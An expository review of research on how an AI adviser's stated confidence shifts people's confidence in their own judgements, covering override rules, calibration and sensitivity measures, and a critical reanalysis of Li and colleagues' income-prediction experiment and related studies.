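# How an AI's stated confidence shifts people's confidence in their own judgement

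## Self-confidence, AI confidence and when to override an AI

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. Suppose a woman reads a short profile of a stranger (age, education, occupation, hours worked per week) and has to judge whether the stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. She answers yes and puts her chance of being right at 80%. An AI trained on tens of thousands of similar profiles answers no, with a stated confidence of 70%. She cannot look up the stranger's income, so she has to decide from the two answers and their confidence levels.

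Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, used this task to test whether AI confidence changes self-confidence. *Self-confidence* is the probability a person gives that her own answer is right, stated before she sees the AI's answer to that item. Participants gave their answer and their self-confidence in one movement of a slider. They moved it left of the middle for an income under $50,000 or right for one above it, and further out the surer they were, from 51% to 100%. *AI confidence* is the certainty an AI states for its answer, as a number or in words. The AI in this experiment was a random forest, a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees, and it displayed the probability it assigned to its prediction.

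*Final confidence* is the probability the person gives, after seeing the advice, that her final answer is right. She can report 80% before the advice and 60% after it without contradicting herself, because the AI's disagreement is evidence about that item. A change in self-confidence is harder to justify, since she reports it before the AI has told her anything about the item.

An *override* is a decision to keep one's own answer when the AI gives a different one. It is beneficial if one's own answer is right and harmful if the AI's answer is right. Engineers also use the word for intervening in a machine that otherwise acts by itself. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) separates such systems from advisory AI, which gives its input and leaves the decision to the person. This section covers advisory AI. Most research on advice between humans uses the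 same arrangement, called a "judge-advisor system".

A person can commit to an answer before seeing the AI's (*answer-first*) or give one after seeing it (*advice-first*). Only answer-first can measure self-confidence, because under advice-first the person has already seen the AI's answer when they first rate their confidence. Whether answering first also protects their confidence from the AI's influence is a separate question.

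### The override rule

Let *h* be the chance that the person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. On a yes-or-no question they can disagree in two ways. Either she is right and the AI is wrong, which happens with probability *h*(1 − *a*), or the AI is right and she is wrong, with probability *a*(1 − *h*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that her answer is the right one, given that they disagree:

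odds = [*h* / (1 − *h*)] × [(1 − *a*) / *a*]

In the opening case *h* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.7, if we take both numbers at face value. The first factor is 4 and the second is 3/7, so the odds that she is right are 12 to 7, or a 63% chance. Counting gives the same result. Over 100 such items, she is right and the AI wrong on 24, and the AI is right and she is wrong on 14, so she is right in 24 of their 38 disagreements. The AI's disagreement should therefore lower her confidence from 80% to 63%, but her answer is still more likely to be right than the AI's. Had her own chance been 60%, the same disagreement would have left her answer with a 39% chance, and she ought to have switched. The odds exceed 1 exactly when *h* exceeds *a*, so she should override the AI only in that case.

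This is the two-voter case of an older result on combining experts, which Berend and Kontorovich (2013) restate in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. If each expert is right with a known probability *p*, the best way to decide between two options is a vote in which each expert's weight is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). When two experts disagree, the one with the larger weight wins. The proof assumes that errors are independent and that both options are equally likely to be true. Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as truly restrictive, since anyone with past data can estimate how often each option is true and allow for it.

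People and AIs rarely make independent errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compared language models' forecasts with 7,383 human forecasts and found that the errors were positively correlated. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes this correlation in its model of binary decisions, on the reasoning that two parties bring independent information only when it is low.

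The rule still holds when the two parties share more of their mistakes. For example, if her chance of being right is still 80% and the AI's is still 70%, she alone might be right on 19 items in 100 and the AI alone on 9. Shared errors remove the same number of items from both kinds of disagreement, so the gap between them stays at ten and *h* > *a* is still the condition for overriding. But her answer is now right in 19 of 28 disagreements, or 68%, rather than the 63% that came from assuming independent errors. The two also disagree less often, so the rule applies to fewer items.

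A second limit is that the AI adds something only if *h* or *a* varies from item to item and she can tell when. If she were right 80% of the time on every item and the AI 70%, she would override the AI every time under the rule and finish at 80%, the same as without it. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with two experts of fixed and unequal skill, the optimal vote always follows the better expert and so does no better than that expert alone.

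However, she does not observe *h* and *a*, only her own feeling of certainty and the confidence the AI displays. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) model the AI's side of this problem. The person looks for a switch point, the stated AI confidence at which the AI's actual chance of being right equals her own. She keeps her answer below that point and takes the AI's above it. If the AI is right on only 70% of the items where it displays 90%, she should treat a displayed 90% as 70%. She should also discount her own confidence if it runs too high.

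### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Stated confidence can be a poor guide when it has poor calibration or poor metacognitive sensitivity. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are on average.

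Calibration is separate from the ability to give higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a man rates five answers at 80% and gets four right, then rates another five at 60% and gets three right. His calibration is perfect. If he added 15 points to every rating, he would be overconfident at both levels, but his surer answers would still be right more often, by the same margin. If he instead rated all ten at 70%, his calibration would again be perfect, because seven are right, but his ratings would no longer distinguish one answer from another.

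| Ratings | Five surer items (4 right) | Five less sure items (3 right) | Calibration error (ECE) | Sensitivity (AUROC2) | Expected accuracy with the override rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 0 | 0.62 | 75% |
| 15 points added | 95% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.62 | 70% |
| Same rating throughout | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 70% |

The last column shows his accuracy if he applies the override rule with an AI that is right 70% of the time on every item. With his original ratings, he keeps his own answers on the items he is surer of and takes the AI's on the rest, so he gets 75% right, more than he or the AI would alone. With 15 points added, both his ratings exceed 70%, so he overrides the AI on every item and the gain disappears. If he gives every item the same rating, he has no reason to prefer his own answer or the AI's on any of them, and the gain again disappears.

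Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor sensitivity. If the man learns that his ratings run 15 points high, he can subtract 15, but no arithmetic on ten identical ratings will show which answers are more likely to be right. Li and Steyvers likewise note that engineers can often correct an AI's calibration after training, but that improving its sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some datasets the AI's confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers, and notes that this can happen even when a model is well calibrated on average.

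An AI's sensitivity can matter more than its accuracy. For example, a person who has a 70% chance of being right on every item should always accept the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence. She will then be right 75% of the time. With a weaker AI that is right only 70% of the time overall, but accurately states 90% confidence on half the items and 50% on the other half, she can do better. If she accepts its answers on the first half and overrides them on the second, she will be right 80% of the time. Li and Steyvers call such cases inversion scenarios. In their experiment, 110 participants judged which colour of moving dot was most common. They did better with more sensitive AI advice, and inversions also occurred with real people.

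The usual measure of calibration in this literature is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Li and colleagues sort a participant's answers into four bins by stated confidence. For each bin they take the gap between the share of right answers and the mean confidence, ignore its sign, and then average the gaps, with more weight on the bins that hold more answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

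Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, N is the total number of answers, acc(Bₘ) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their mean confidence. An ECE of zero means that mean confidence matches accuracy in every bin. In the ten-item example, each rating level has its own bin. After the addition, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.15 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.15.

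An ECE of 0.15 may mean too much confidence or too little, so some researchers use a simpler signed measure, mean confidence minus mean accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. ECE is also rarely zero in small samples, even when calibration is perfect. Li and colleagues gave each participant 40 items per stage, or about ten per bin if the answers spread evenly, and a perfectly calibrated person would still show an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. Comparisons between stages of the same length are therefore more informative than the absolute level of ECE.

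The common measure of sensitivity is the *area under the type 2 ROC curve*, or AUROC2. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory. Type 1 analysis measures how well someone tells two states of the world apart, such as high and low incomes, while type 2 analysis measures how well her confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. AUROC2 is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

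Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe how to build the curve. Pick a cut-off on the confidence scale. Find the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it, and plot the first against the second. Repeat for every cut-off, join the points and measure the area underneath. In the ten-item example the only useful cut-off lies between 60% and 80%. Four of the seven right answers stand above it and one of the three wrong answers does, which gives an area of 0.62. Adding 15 points to the ratings moves the cut-off along with them and changes nothing else. (This holds only while there is room on the scale: ratings of 90% and 100% would both end up at 100%, and the distinction between them would be gone.)

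Fleming and Lau also give a more extreme example of a person who rates every right answer at 90% and every error at 80% but is right only 60% of the time. Her confidence averages 86%, so her calibration is bad, but her AUROC2 would be a perfect 1.

*The future of metacognition research* describes AUROC2 as independent of a person's average confidence but not of how well she performs the task. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, checked 17 measures against large existing datasets and found that AUROC2 rose steeply as the task got easier. It also rose moderately when he recoded the ratings to raise average confidence, which is a problem for research on shifts in average confidence. With 50 trials, estimates from the two halves of a person's data had an average correlation of only 0.42 across the measures, compared with 0.86 with 100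 trials. An AUROC2 from a 40-item stage would therefore be a weak basis for ranking individuals, though an average over many people could still be useful.

### The self-assessment behind the rule

People rely heavily on their own sense of certainty. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge the direction of moving dots, state their confidence, see the judgement and confidence of an adviser they knew was artificial, and then give a final answer. After each item, participants got feedback on whether their answer was right. Compared with a Bayesian model that made the best use of the same information, they gave too much weight to their own judgements and their own confidence. This persisted in a second experiment, in which the researchers told participants how accurate and how well calibrated they and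 the adviser were. The answers were directions on a circle, so participants could compromise, which a yes-or-no question does not allow. Still, if people overweight their self-confidence, errors in it will do more harm to their decisions.

The formal accounts mostly leave such errors out. Li and Steyvers assume a perfectly calibrated human in their derivation, and the override rule above treats *h* as unaffected by the AI's stated confidence. Li and colleagues, however, found that self-confidence moves toward AI confidence. *Confidence convergence* here means the movement of a person's confidence toward the level a partner states; it is also called confidence alignment or confidence matching. *Carry-over* is the part of such a shift that remains on later items done without the partner.

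The rule works only if the AI's stated confidence has not already shifted the person's self-assessment. The man in the ten-item example is right 60% of the time on his less sure items and rates his confidence at 60%, so he rightly defers to an AI that is right 70% of the time. Suppose he then spends a session with an AI that usually states 90% confidence, and afterwards rates himself at 75% on the same kind of item without having become any better at it. He will now override the 70% AI when it disagrees with him on such items, and over many items he will keep answers that are right 60% of the time while rejecting advice that is right 70% of the time.

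## The main experiment on convergence toward AI confidence

The direct evidence that AI confidence shifts self-confidence comes from one experiment, the income study by Li and colleagues. They recruited 270 adults in the United States from an online panel. Each participant judged 120 profiles in three stages of 40, working alone in the first stage, with the AI in the second, and alone again in the third. No profile appeared twice, so nobody could reuse an answer from an earlier stage.

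### Three stages of forty profiles

The researchers picked the 40 profiles for the AI stage by hand. The AI was right on 32 of them (80%), and its displayed confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated over the whole stage. Its confidence had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points across profiles. Every participant saw the same 40 predictions with the same confidence levels, in a random order.

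On each profile in the AI stage, participants submitted their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI's confidence on a profile could therefore affect only their confidence on later profiles. A participant's average confidence for the stage combines ratings made after seeing different numbers of AI predictions, from none at the first profile to 39 at the last.

Li and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six groups of 45, which differed in the AI's role and in whether participants got feedback. There were three roles:

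- As an adviser, the AI gave its prediction and the participant then made the final decision.
- As a peer, the AI had equal standing. The computer took the answer of whichever party was more confident and chose at random if they tied.
- As a supervised decision-maker, the AI decided every case. The participant's own answer had no effect on the outcome, and she only watched.

In all three stages, half the participants got feedback after each profile on whether they had been right. In the AI stage, they also learned whether the AI had been right. The other half learned their scores only at the end.

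Everyone earned $6, plus $2 for each stage in which their accuracy exceeded 90%. The bonus depended on accuracy alone, so participants had no financial reason to report their confidence carefully. In the peer role they had a reason to distort it, since a higher rating made it more likely that their own answer would count. Li and colleagues mention this possibility.

### How the experiment measures convergence

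For each stage, Li and colleagues average a participant's 40 self-confidence ratings and take the distance between that average and the AI's:

gap = |*C* − 80.4|

Here *C* is the participant's mean self-confidence in the stage, in per cent. A participant who averages 70% in the first stage has a gap of 10.4 points. If she averages 74% in the AI stage, the gap falls to 6.4, and the researchers count this decrease as convergence. A participant whose average drops from 88% to 84% also counts as converging, because his gap falls from 7.6 to 3.6.

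The measure compares averages, so it does not show whether people became more confident on the particular profiles where the AI was more confident. It also does not capture the direction in which confidence moved. Li and colleagues adopted it from research on pairs of humans, where each pair has its own level to converge on. In the income study, all 270 participants have the same target, which affects the interpretation below.

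### Results

The average gap shrank when participants worked with the AI and partly grew back when they worked alone again. The table gives the size of each change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Negative values mean a smaller gap than in the first stage. The last column is the second change divided by the first.

| Participants | With the AI | Alone afterwards | Share of the change that remained |
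|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | −0.42 | −0.30 | 71% |
| Without feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 | 78% |
| With feedback | −0.32 | −0.18 (not significant) | 58% |

These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions. Among the 90 people advised by the AI, the gap in the AI stage averaged 7.9 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the spread was similar in the other groups and stages, a *d* of −0.42 corresponds to a little over two percentage points of confidence, and −0.30 to about one and a half.

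Feedback reduced the change. Li and colleagues assigned it at random, so they can compare the two halves of the sample directly, and the pattern across stages differed significantly between them (*p* = 0.024). With feedback, the gap in the final stage did not differ significantly from the gap at baseline (*p* = 0.09) or in the AI stage (*p* = 0.16), and its estimated size lies between the two. The data are compatible with no carry-over, but also with one about half the size of that without feedback, so we can't conclude that feedback abolished it.

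Li and colleagues explain the feedback result by saying that participants' confidence was influenced by their own results as well as by the AI's confidence. Participants were right on about 64% of the profiles when they answered by themselves, and seeing this in the feedback moved their confidence toward 64% and away from the AI's 80%. If this explanation is correct, feedback would have had the opposite effect on people whose accuracy was close to the AI's confidence, moving their confidence toward the AI's.

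The AI's role made no detectable difference. People who only watched the AI decide showed about as much change as those who took its advice or shared decisions with it. With 90 people in each role, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but a large one is unlikely.

Accuracy did not change across the three stages (*p* = 0.87), so most participants became more confident in their answers without getting better at the task. In the adviser role, their final confidence was even closer to the AI's level.

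### Other reasons for the gap to shrink

Li and colleagues call the study a randomised experiment. They randomised feedback and the AI's role, but not the AI's confidence level, which was the same for everybody, or the presence of an AI, since all 270 people worked with one. The central finding therefore rests on comparing the same people before, during and after their work with the AI. Anything else that changed between the stages could have contributed to the finding.

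This matters more because most participants were below the AI's level rather than evenly split around it. In the AI stage, 245 of the 270 averaged less than 80.4%, and in the final stage 241 did. If a participant stays below the AI's level, the gap shrinks by exactly as much as their confidence rises, whatever the reason for the rise. So for about nine participants in ten, the convergence measure mostly reflects rising confidence.

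Such growth could have several causes. Practising on forty profiles may make the task feel familiar even if performance doesn't improve. The AI's agreement may also have reassured participants. In the adviser role, its prediction matched the participant's first answer on at least 69% of profiles, and people who repeatedly see a trained model agree with them have some reason to think better of their own judgement. That would raise their confidence whether the model displayed 75% or 95%.

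The profiles could also have caused the rise in confidence during the AI stage. Each of the three stages used a different set of 40 profiles, which was the same for all participants, and only the order within each set varied. If the second set felt easier, confidence would have risen in the AI stage even without the AI's influence. The stable accuracy makes a large difference in actual difficulty unlikely, but people can find a set of questions easier without doing better on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty within the stages. Rotating the three sets among participants would have removed the problem.

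The AI's accuracy and average confidence were also both about 80%, so participants may have moved toward the number on the screen, or they may have judged how good the AI was and adjusted their view of the task to match. Only the feedback groups learned directly how often the AI was right, and their confidence moved less, the opposite of what one would expect if they were mainly responding to the AI's accuracy. However, they also learned how often they themselves were wrong, which may have affected their confidence too.

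### The authors' replies

Li and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They first reply that accuracy stayed the same, so participants cannot have become more confident because they had learned to do the task better. But participants could still have become more confident through familiarity, reassurance or an easier-looking set of profiles, none of which requires any improvement in accuracy.

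Their second reply is that confidence moved in both directions. Some participants who began above the AI's level came down, while others who began below it went up, so the AI cannot simply have raised everyone's confidence. This is the better of the two arguments, because a uniform rise would have moved the high starters further from the AI's level. But regression to the mean would also bring some of them down. A person's average in any one stage depends partly on chance, including which profiles came up, her mood and how she used the slider. If her average was unusually high, chance probably helped raise it and is unlikely to raise the next one as much. Her next average will therefore tend to be lower even if nothing has influenced her.

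An example with invented numbers shows how the two causes combine. Suppose participants' averages in the first stage follow a bell curve around 70%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. In the second stage the group average rises to 73% for some reason unrelated to the AI's displayed confidence, and the spread stays the same. Suppose also that a person's averages in the two stages have a correlation of 0.7. Her expected second average is then

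73 + 0.7 × (first average − 70)

Someone who starts at 60% can expect to rise to 66%, and someone who starts at 88% can expect to fall to about 86%. People on either side of 80% tend to move toward it, so they seem to be converging on an AI with a confidence of about 80%, although in this example no one has paid any attention to the AI's confidence. The average distance from 80.4% also shrinks, from 10.6 points to 8.0. This gives a *d* of nearly −0.5, a slightly larger effect than Li and colleagues found.

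The alternative explanation requires a general rise in confidence as well as regression to the mean. Regression alone changes which participants have high or low confidence, but if the average and spread stay the same, so does the average gap. Comparing spreads would help distinguish the two explanations, because real convergence on a common level should make participants' averages more alike, while a general rise plus regression to the mean need not.

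Linguists have met a similar difficulty when studying whether people in conversation pick up each other's pronunciation. They often compare a speaker's distance from a partner before and after exposure, the same calculation that Li and colleagues use. Sanker and Cohen Priva (2019) examined the method's weaknesses in *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence*. One known problem is that speakers who start further from their partner appear to converge more, even in data without any convergence.

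In the third stage, the gap grew again once the AI was gone (*p* = 0.002). If practice alone had raised confidence, the gap should have kept shrinking over these final 40 profiles, or at least levelled off. Its partial return suggests that something about the AI's presence had raised people's confidence, unless the third set of profiles happened to feel harder than the second. This result does not show that the displayed confidence level was the cause, because the AI's agreement and reassurance disappeared at the same time.

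The randomised feedback also does not show whether the gap changed because of convergence or because people generally grow more confident over a session. If people do generally grow more confident, regularly learning that they are wrong on a third of the profiles should limit that growth. Feedback would therefore shrink the change in the gap under either explanation.

Li and colleagues concede part of this in their discussion of limits. They note that most participants began less confident than the AI and so had to gain confidence to converge, which they call a possible confound. They add that other mechanisms could also raise confidence, perhaps to a different degree in each role, and that their design could not separate them. They also caution against generalising from a low-stakes task that needs no expertise, an AI with fixed accuracy that displayed only numbers, and a sample that mostly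 agreed with the AI.

The existing data might still allow a partial test. Each participant saw the profiles in a different random order, so one person may have reached a given profile just after seeing three predictions at 95%, and another just after seeing three at 65%. If displayed confidence drives the effect, people in the first situation should, on average, report more confidence in their own judgement of that profile. The test would only detect short-lived effects, but a positive result would be better evidence than the change in the stage averages, because the profile would be the same and only chance would determine the difference in exposure.

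### People who worked without an AI

A separate experiment gives some idea of what a group without an AI might have done. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. For the second and third events, 146 randomly assigned participants received a plan written by GPT-4, while the other 154 planned all four events alone. Everyone planned the first and fourth events alone, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before starting each one.

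Self-confidence was slightly lower before the fourth event than before the first. It fell equally in the group that had worked with the AI and the group that had not (*p* = 0.997 for a difference between them), so working with the AI had no apparent lasting effect on self-confidence.

Both findings lend some support to Li and colleagues. Practice did not make people more confident here, so confidence does not necessarily rise over a session. Exposure to an AI that displayed no confidence level also had no detectable effect on later self-confidence, as one would expect if the displayed level is what changes it. But the tasks are very different. Four written plans may not feel as routine as 120 quick judgements, and two events with an AI give much less exposure than 40 profiles. A group that judged the income profiles without any AI would be a much better comparison.

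Colombatto and colleagues did find a change on the events where the AI helped. Participants rated themselves again after finishing each plan, and among those who had received advice, the second rating depended less on the first. The researchers interpret this as the advice boosting self-confidence, but the evidence for a boost is weak because they found no overall difference in the same analysis between the later ratings of people with and without advice (*p* = 0.999). Participants were also rating a plan they had just written with the AI's text beside it, so these ratings are closer to final confidence than to self-confidence.

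### Experiments that vary the AI's confidence

The most useful follow-up would randomly assign people to AIs that give the same answers at different confidence levels. Suppose participants start at 75% confidence, and one AI averages 65% while another averages 90%. If people converge toward the AI's confidence, the first AI will lower their self-confidence and the second will raise it. If working with an AI generally boosts self-confidence, it will rise in both groups. Researchers have run such experiments with partners that participants believed were human. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have done so with an AI and then measured self-confidence on later items.

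Part of the same team had used most of the income study's design in an earlier experiment. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer.

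Participants adopted the AI's advice more often when it stated higher confidence. They adopted it 40% of the time when its confidence averaged 60%, 57% of the time at 70%, and 70% of the time at 80%, although the advice was equally good in all three groups. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. This experiment measured people's decisions, their accuracy and their trust in the AI. Asking them to rate their self-confidence with their first answer would have provided the comparison that the income study lacks. Li and colleagues list overconfident and underconfident AIs among the next things to test.

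Several papers from 2026 describe similar studies but measure different things. *Learning to Trust* (2026) gave different groups AIs with different patterns of confidence scores over 50 trials, but participants predicted whether the AI was right and did not rate answers of their own. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared high and low AI certainty and found that people were more confident when the AI's certainty was high. However, they had seen the advice when they made their decisions, so the study measured their final confidence.

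*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured people's confidence in themselves while comparing several ways of showing how uncertain a language model was. Average self-confidence ranged from 4.25 in the baseline condition down to 3.96 with the display that marked uncertainty in the relations within the model's answer. Convergence would predict a change in this direction if people who see more signs of doubt in the AI become more doubtful themselves. The paper interprets the result as the display drawing attention to the task's complexity, which would also make a sensible person less sure. The analysis was exploratory, and the conditions differed in how uncertainty was displayed, not in how confident the model was.

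*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports the result that fits least well with convergence. The AI withheld its advice on some questions, and the instructions described the advice it did give as high-confidence. On later questions, participants who had worked with this AI were no more or less confident in their own answers, before seeing advice, than a control group. The experiment assigned participants at random and measured self-confidence in the sense used here. But the treatment also changed how often the AI gave advice, and a general description may have less influence than a number beside every answer. The finding limits how far the income result generalises but doesn't contradict it.

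### What later accounts make of the result

The income study won an Honourable Mention at CHI 2025, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Later accounts have tended to state its result more strongly than its design supports. In the second stage, participants answered and rated their own confidence before seeing the AI's estimate and confidence. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), a feature from the researchers' own university, wrongly says that they made their predictions afterwards.

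All participants saw the same mix of AI confidence levels, which varied by profile, and the main analysis compares participants with the AI's overall average of 80.4%. The experiment had no hesitant AI, although the feature also reports that people take on an AI's high or low confidence and that highly confident participants became less confident when the AI was hesitant.

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) uses the study to support a broader theory of "metacognitive decoupling", in which AI assistance improves people's work faster than it improves their understanding, and people judge their own ability by the improved work. Koch writes that participants who had worked with a high-confidence AI kept an elevated self-confidence afterwards. This suggests a comparison with people who had worked with a low-confidence AI, but the study had no such group. "Elevated" also applies only to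 the majority, since convergence would lower the confidence of anyone who began above 80.4%.

Koch calls confidence transfer "a robust mechanism", citing the income study and an experiment by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck, who found that people follow risky advice too readily when they know it comes from an AI. The second experiment concerns reliance on advice and does not show that an AI's certainty changes how people rate their own unaided answers, so the claim about self-confidence still depends on the income study alone. Koch acknowledges in his conclusion that the direct evidence covers few kinds of task and that some of the studies he cites, including those on confidence transfer, address only part of his model.

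Li and colleagues also overstate the case in one place, their advice to designers. They write that self-confidence changes whenever people observe an AI's confidence, regardless of the form of collaboration. The experiment covered three forms of collaboration, with one AI at one average level of confidence, and did not include people who saw the AI's predictions without its confidence.

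## Confidence in the final answer after seeing AI advice

Final confidence should usually differ from self-confidence, because the AI's answer is evidence about the correct answer. Li and colleagues found that final confidence in the income study was much closer to the AI's confidence than self-confidence was. To judge whether this is a problem, we need to know how confident participants would have been if they had used the advice well.

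The two ratings may also refer to different answers. Suppose a man answers that a stranger earns more than $50,000 and puts his chance of being right at 70%. The AI disagrees, he switches to its answer, and he now puts his chance at 75%. His rating has gone up by five points, but his belief that the stranger earns more than $50,000 has dropped from 70% to 25%. A comparison of average ratings before and after advice would count him as slightly more confident, even though he changed his answer.

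### A benchmark for final confidence

Participants in the income study were right on about 64% of the profiles when they answered alone, and the AI was right on 80%. Suppose a participant's errors are independent of the AI's, and she knows both figures but can't tell easy profiles from hard ones. Over 1,000 profiles, she and the AI would both be right on 512 and both wrong on 72. Each profile has only two possible answers, so they would give the same answer whenever both were wrong, and would agree on 584 profiles in total, or 58%. They would disagree on the other 416, with the AI right on 288 and the participant right on 128.

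When the AI agrees with her, her calibrated final confidence is 512 out of 584, or 88%. When it disagrees, she should switch to its answer, which is right on 288 of the 416 profiles, and report 69%. Her average confidence over all 1,000 profiles is then 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy. The two are equal because she ends up with the AI's answer every time, so she is right as often as it is, and a calibrated person's average confidence equals her accuracy.

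If a well-calibrated person follows a better AI that is also well calibrated, her mean final confidence will match the AI's mean confidence, even if she doesn't copy the number it displays.

A man who copies the AI's 80% into the box on every profile also has a mean of 80%, so the mean alone can't distinguish him from her. On individual profiles, she is 19 points more confident after agreement than after disagreement, while he is equally confident after both. The mean also hides mistakes in self-assessment. Someone who is right 64% of the time but believes it is 74% would calculate 92% after agreement and 58% after disagreement. Both figures are wrong, but they average 78%, which is close to the AI's 80%.

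In practice an AI's confidence varies from item to item, and a good updater takes this into account. If *h* is her chance of being right and *a* is the AI's, and their errors are independent, the odds that a shared answer is right are

odds after agreement = [*h* / (1 − *h*)] × [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

If *h* is 64% and the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 94% when the AI accurately displays 90% confidence, but only to 73% when it accurately displays 60%. If the AI disagrees, under the override rule she should take its answer with 84% confidence when it displays 90%, and keep her own with 54% confidence when it displays 60%. Her final confidence should therefore rise and fall with the AI's.

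#### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors doesn't fit the income study. Participants' first answers matched the AI's on at least 69% of the profiles, rather than the 58% expected if their errors were independent. To reach 69% with independent errors, participants would have needed to be about 82% accurate, but they were only 64% accurate. They and the AI must often have been wrong on the same profiles, perhaps because the same details misled both.

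Agreement between a person and an AI is less informative when they tend to make the same errors. Shared errors change how confident a person who updates well should be after agreement and after disagreement, but if she follows the AI every time, her mean confidence stays the same. In the table, her accuracy stays at 64% and the AI's at 80%.

| How often they agree | Confidence after agreement | Confidence in the AI's answer after disagreement | Mean |
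|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (independent errors) | 88% | 69% | 80% |
| 69% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| 73% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the AI is right 80% of the time whether or not she agrees with it. Her own answer adds no information to the AI's, so she would be calibrated if she copied the AI's average confidence.

The income study may have been close to this point. Participants' first and final answers both matched the AI's on 69% of profiles, and their final answer differed from the AI's on another 12%. They may have first agreed with the AI on some of that 12%, so the initial rate of agreement was between 69% and 81%. It was probably near 69%, because people seldom abandon an answer that an adviser has just supported. Even at 69%, a good updater's confidence after agreement and after disagreement would differ by only six points, which makes it hard to tell her from someone who copies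 the AI's stated confidence.

### Final confidence in the income study

Among the 90 people in the adviser role, the average distance between their confidence and the AI's mean confidence fell from 7.94 points for first answers to 2.98 points for final answers. The researchers suggest that people who consider an AI's advice also partly adopt its confidence in that advice.

One explanation is that people adopt the AI's confidence along with its answer. In support of this, the gap was smaller when participants' final answers matched the AI's (3.28 points) than when they overrode it (6.82 points).

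However, we would expect much the same pattern if participants were updating well. They ended up with the AI's answer on 88% of the profiles, and they switched to it in at least 62% of the cases where they had first disagreed. If we take the 69% row of the table and assume that they switched on a random subset of their disagreements, the answers they shared with the AI would have been right about 81% of the time. Calibrated confidence in those answers would have been within a point of the AI's average. When a participant overrides the AI, her confidence depends on what she thinks she knows about that profile, so there is no reason to expect it to be near 80%.

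Chance also widens the gap for overrides. A typical participant overrode the AI on about five of the 40 profiles and accepted its answer on about 35, so the average for overrides varies more by chance. Since the measure doesn't distinguish positive from negative differences, these random deviations don't cancel out across participants.

These results don't prove that participants updated well. The 80% benchmark applies to someone who always follows the AI, but participants overrode it on 12% of the profiles. If they chose those profiles no better than at random, their final accuracy would have been about 74%, and final confidence near 80% would have been too high. If they chose them as well as possible, their final accuracy would have been about 83%. A better test would compare each participant's final confidence with their final accuracy, separately for profiles where the AI agreed with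 them and where it disagreed.

The result for feedback is also compatible with good updating. Feedback reduced the shift in self-confidence, but Li and colleagues found no significant effect of it on final confidence (*p* = 0.32) or on the difference between the gaps for first and final answers (*p* = 0.08). Feedback showed participants their own results and also that the AI was right 80% of the time. The AI's accuracy is a good reason for participants to keep their final confidence near 80% when they accept its answers.

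Repeatedly reporting confidence in a final answer doesn't seem to be necessary for the shift in self-confidence. A participant who has just reported 80% on many final answers could get used to that part of the slider and start there when rating her next first answer. If this habit contributed to the shift, the people the AI advised should have shown a larger shift than those who only watched it decide, but Li and colleagues detected no difference between the roles.

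### Experiments on advice and displayed certainty

*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 458 people classified images. Some received no advice, some saw an AI's advice, and others saw both the advice and how certain the AI was. The results suggest that AI advice can make people overconfident in their final decisions, and that showing the AI's certainty reduces this effect.

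This result can be consistent with the idea that an AI's stated confidence inflates people's own. People who see only an answer have to guess how far to trust it and may trust every answer equally, while seeing the AI's certainty can help them identify the weak ones. The experiment compared showing the AI's certainty with hiding it, not high certainty with low certainty for the same advice, so it didn't test whether final confidence moves toward the level displayed.

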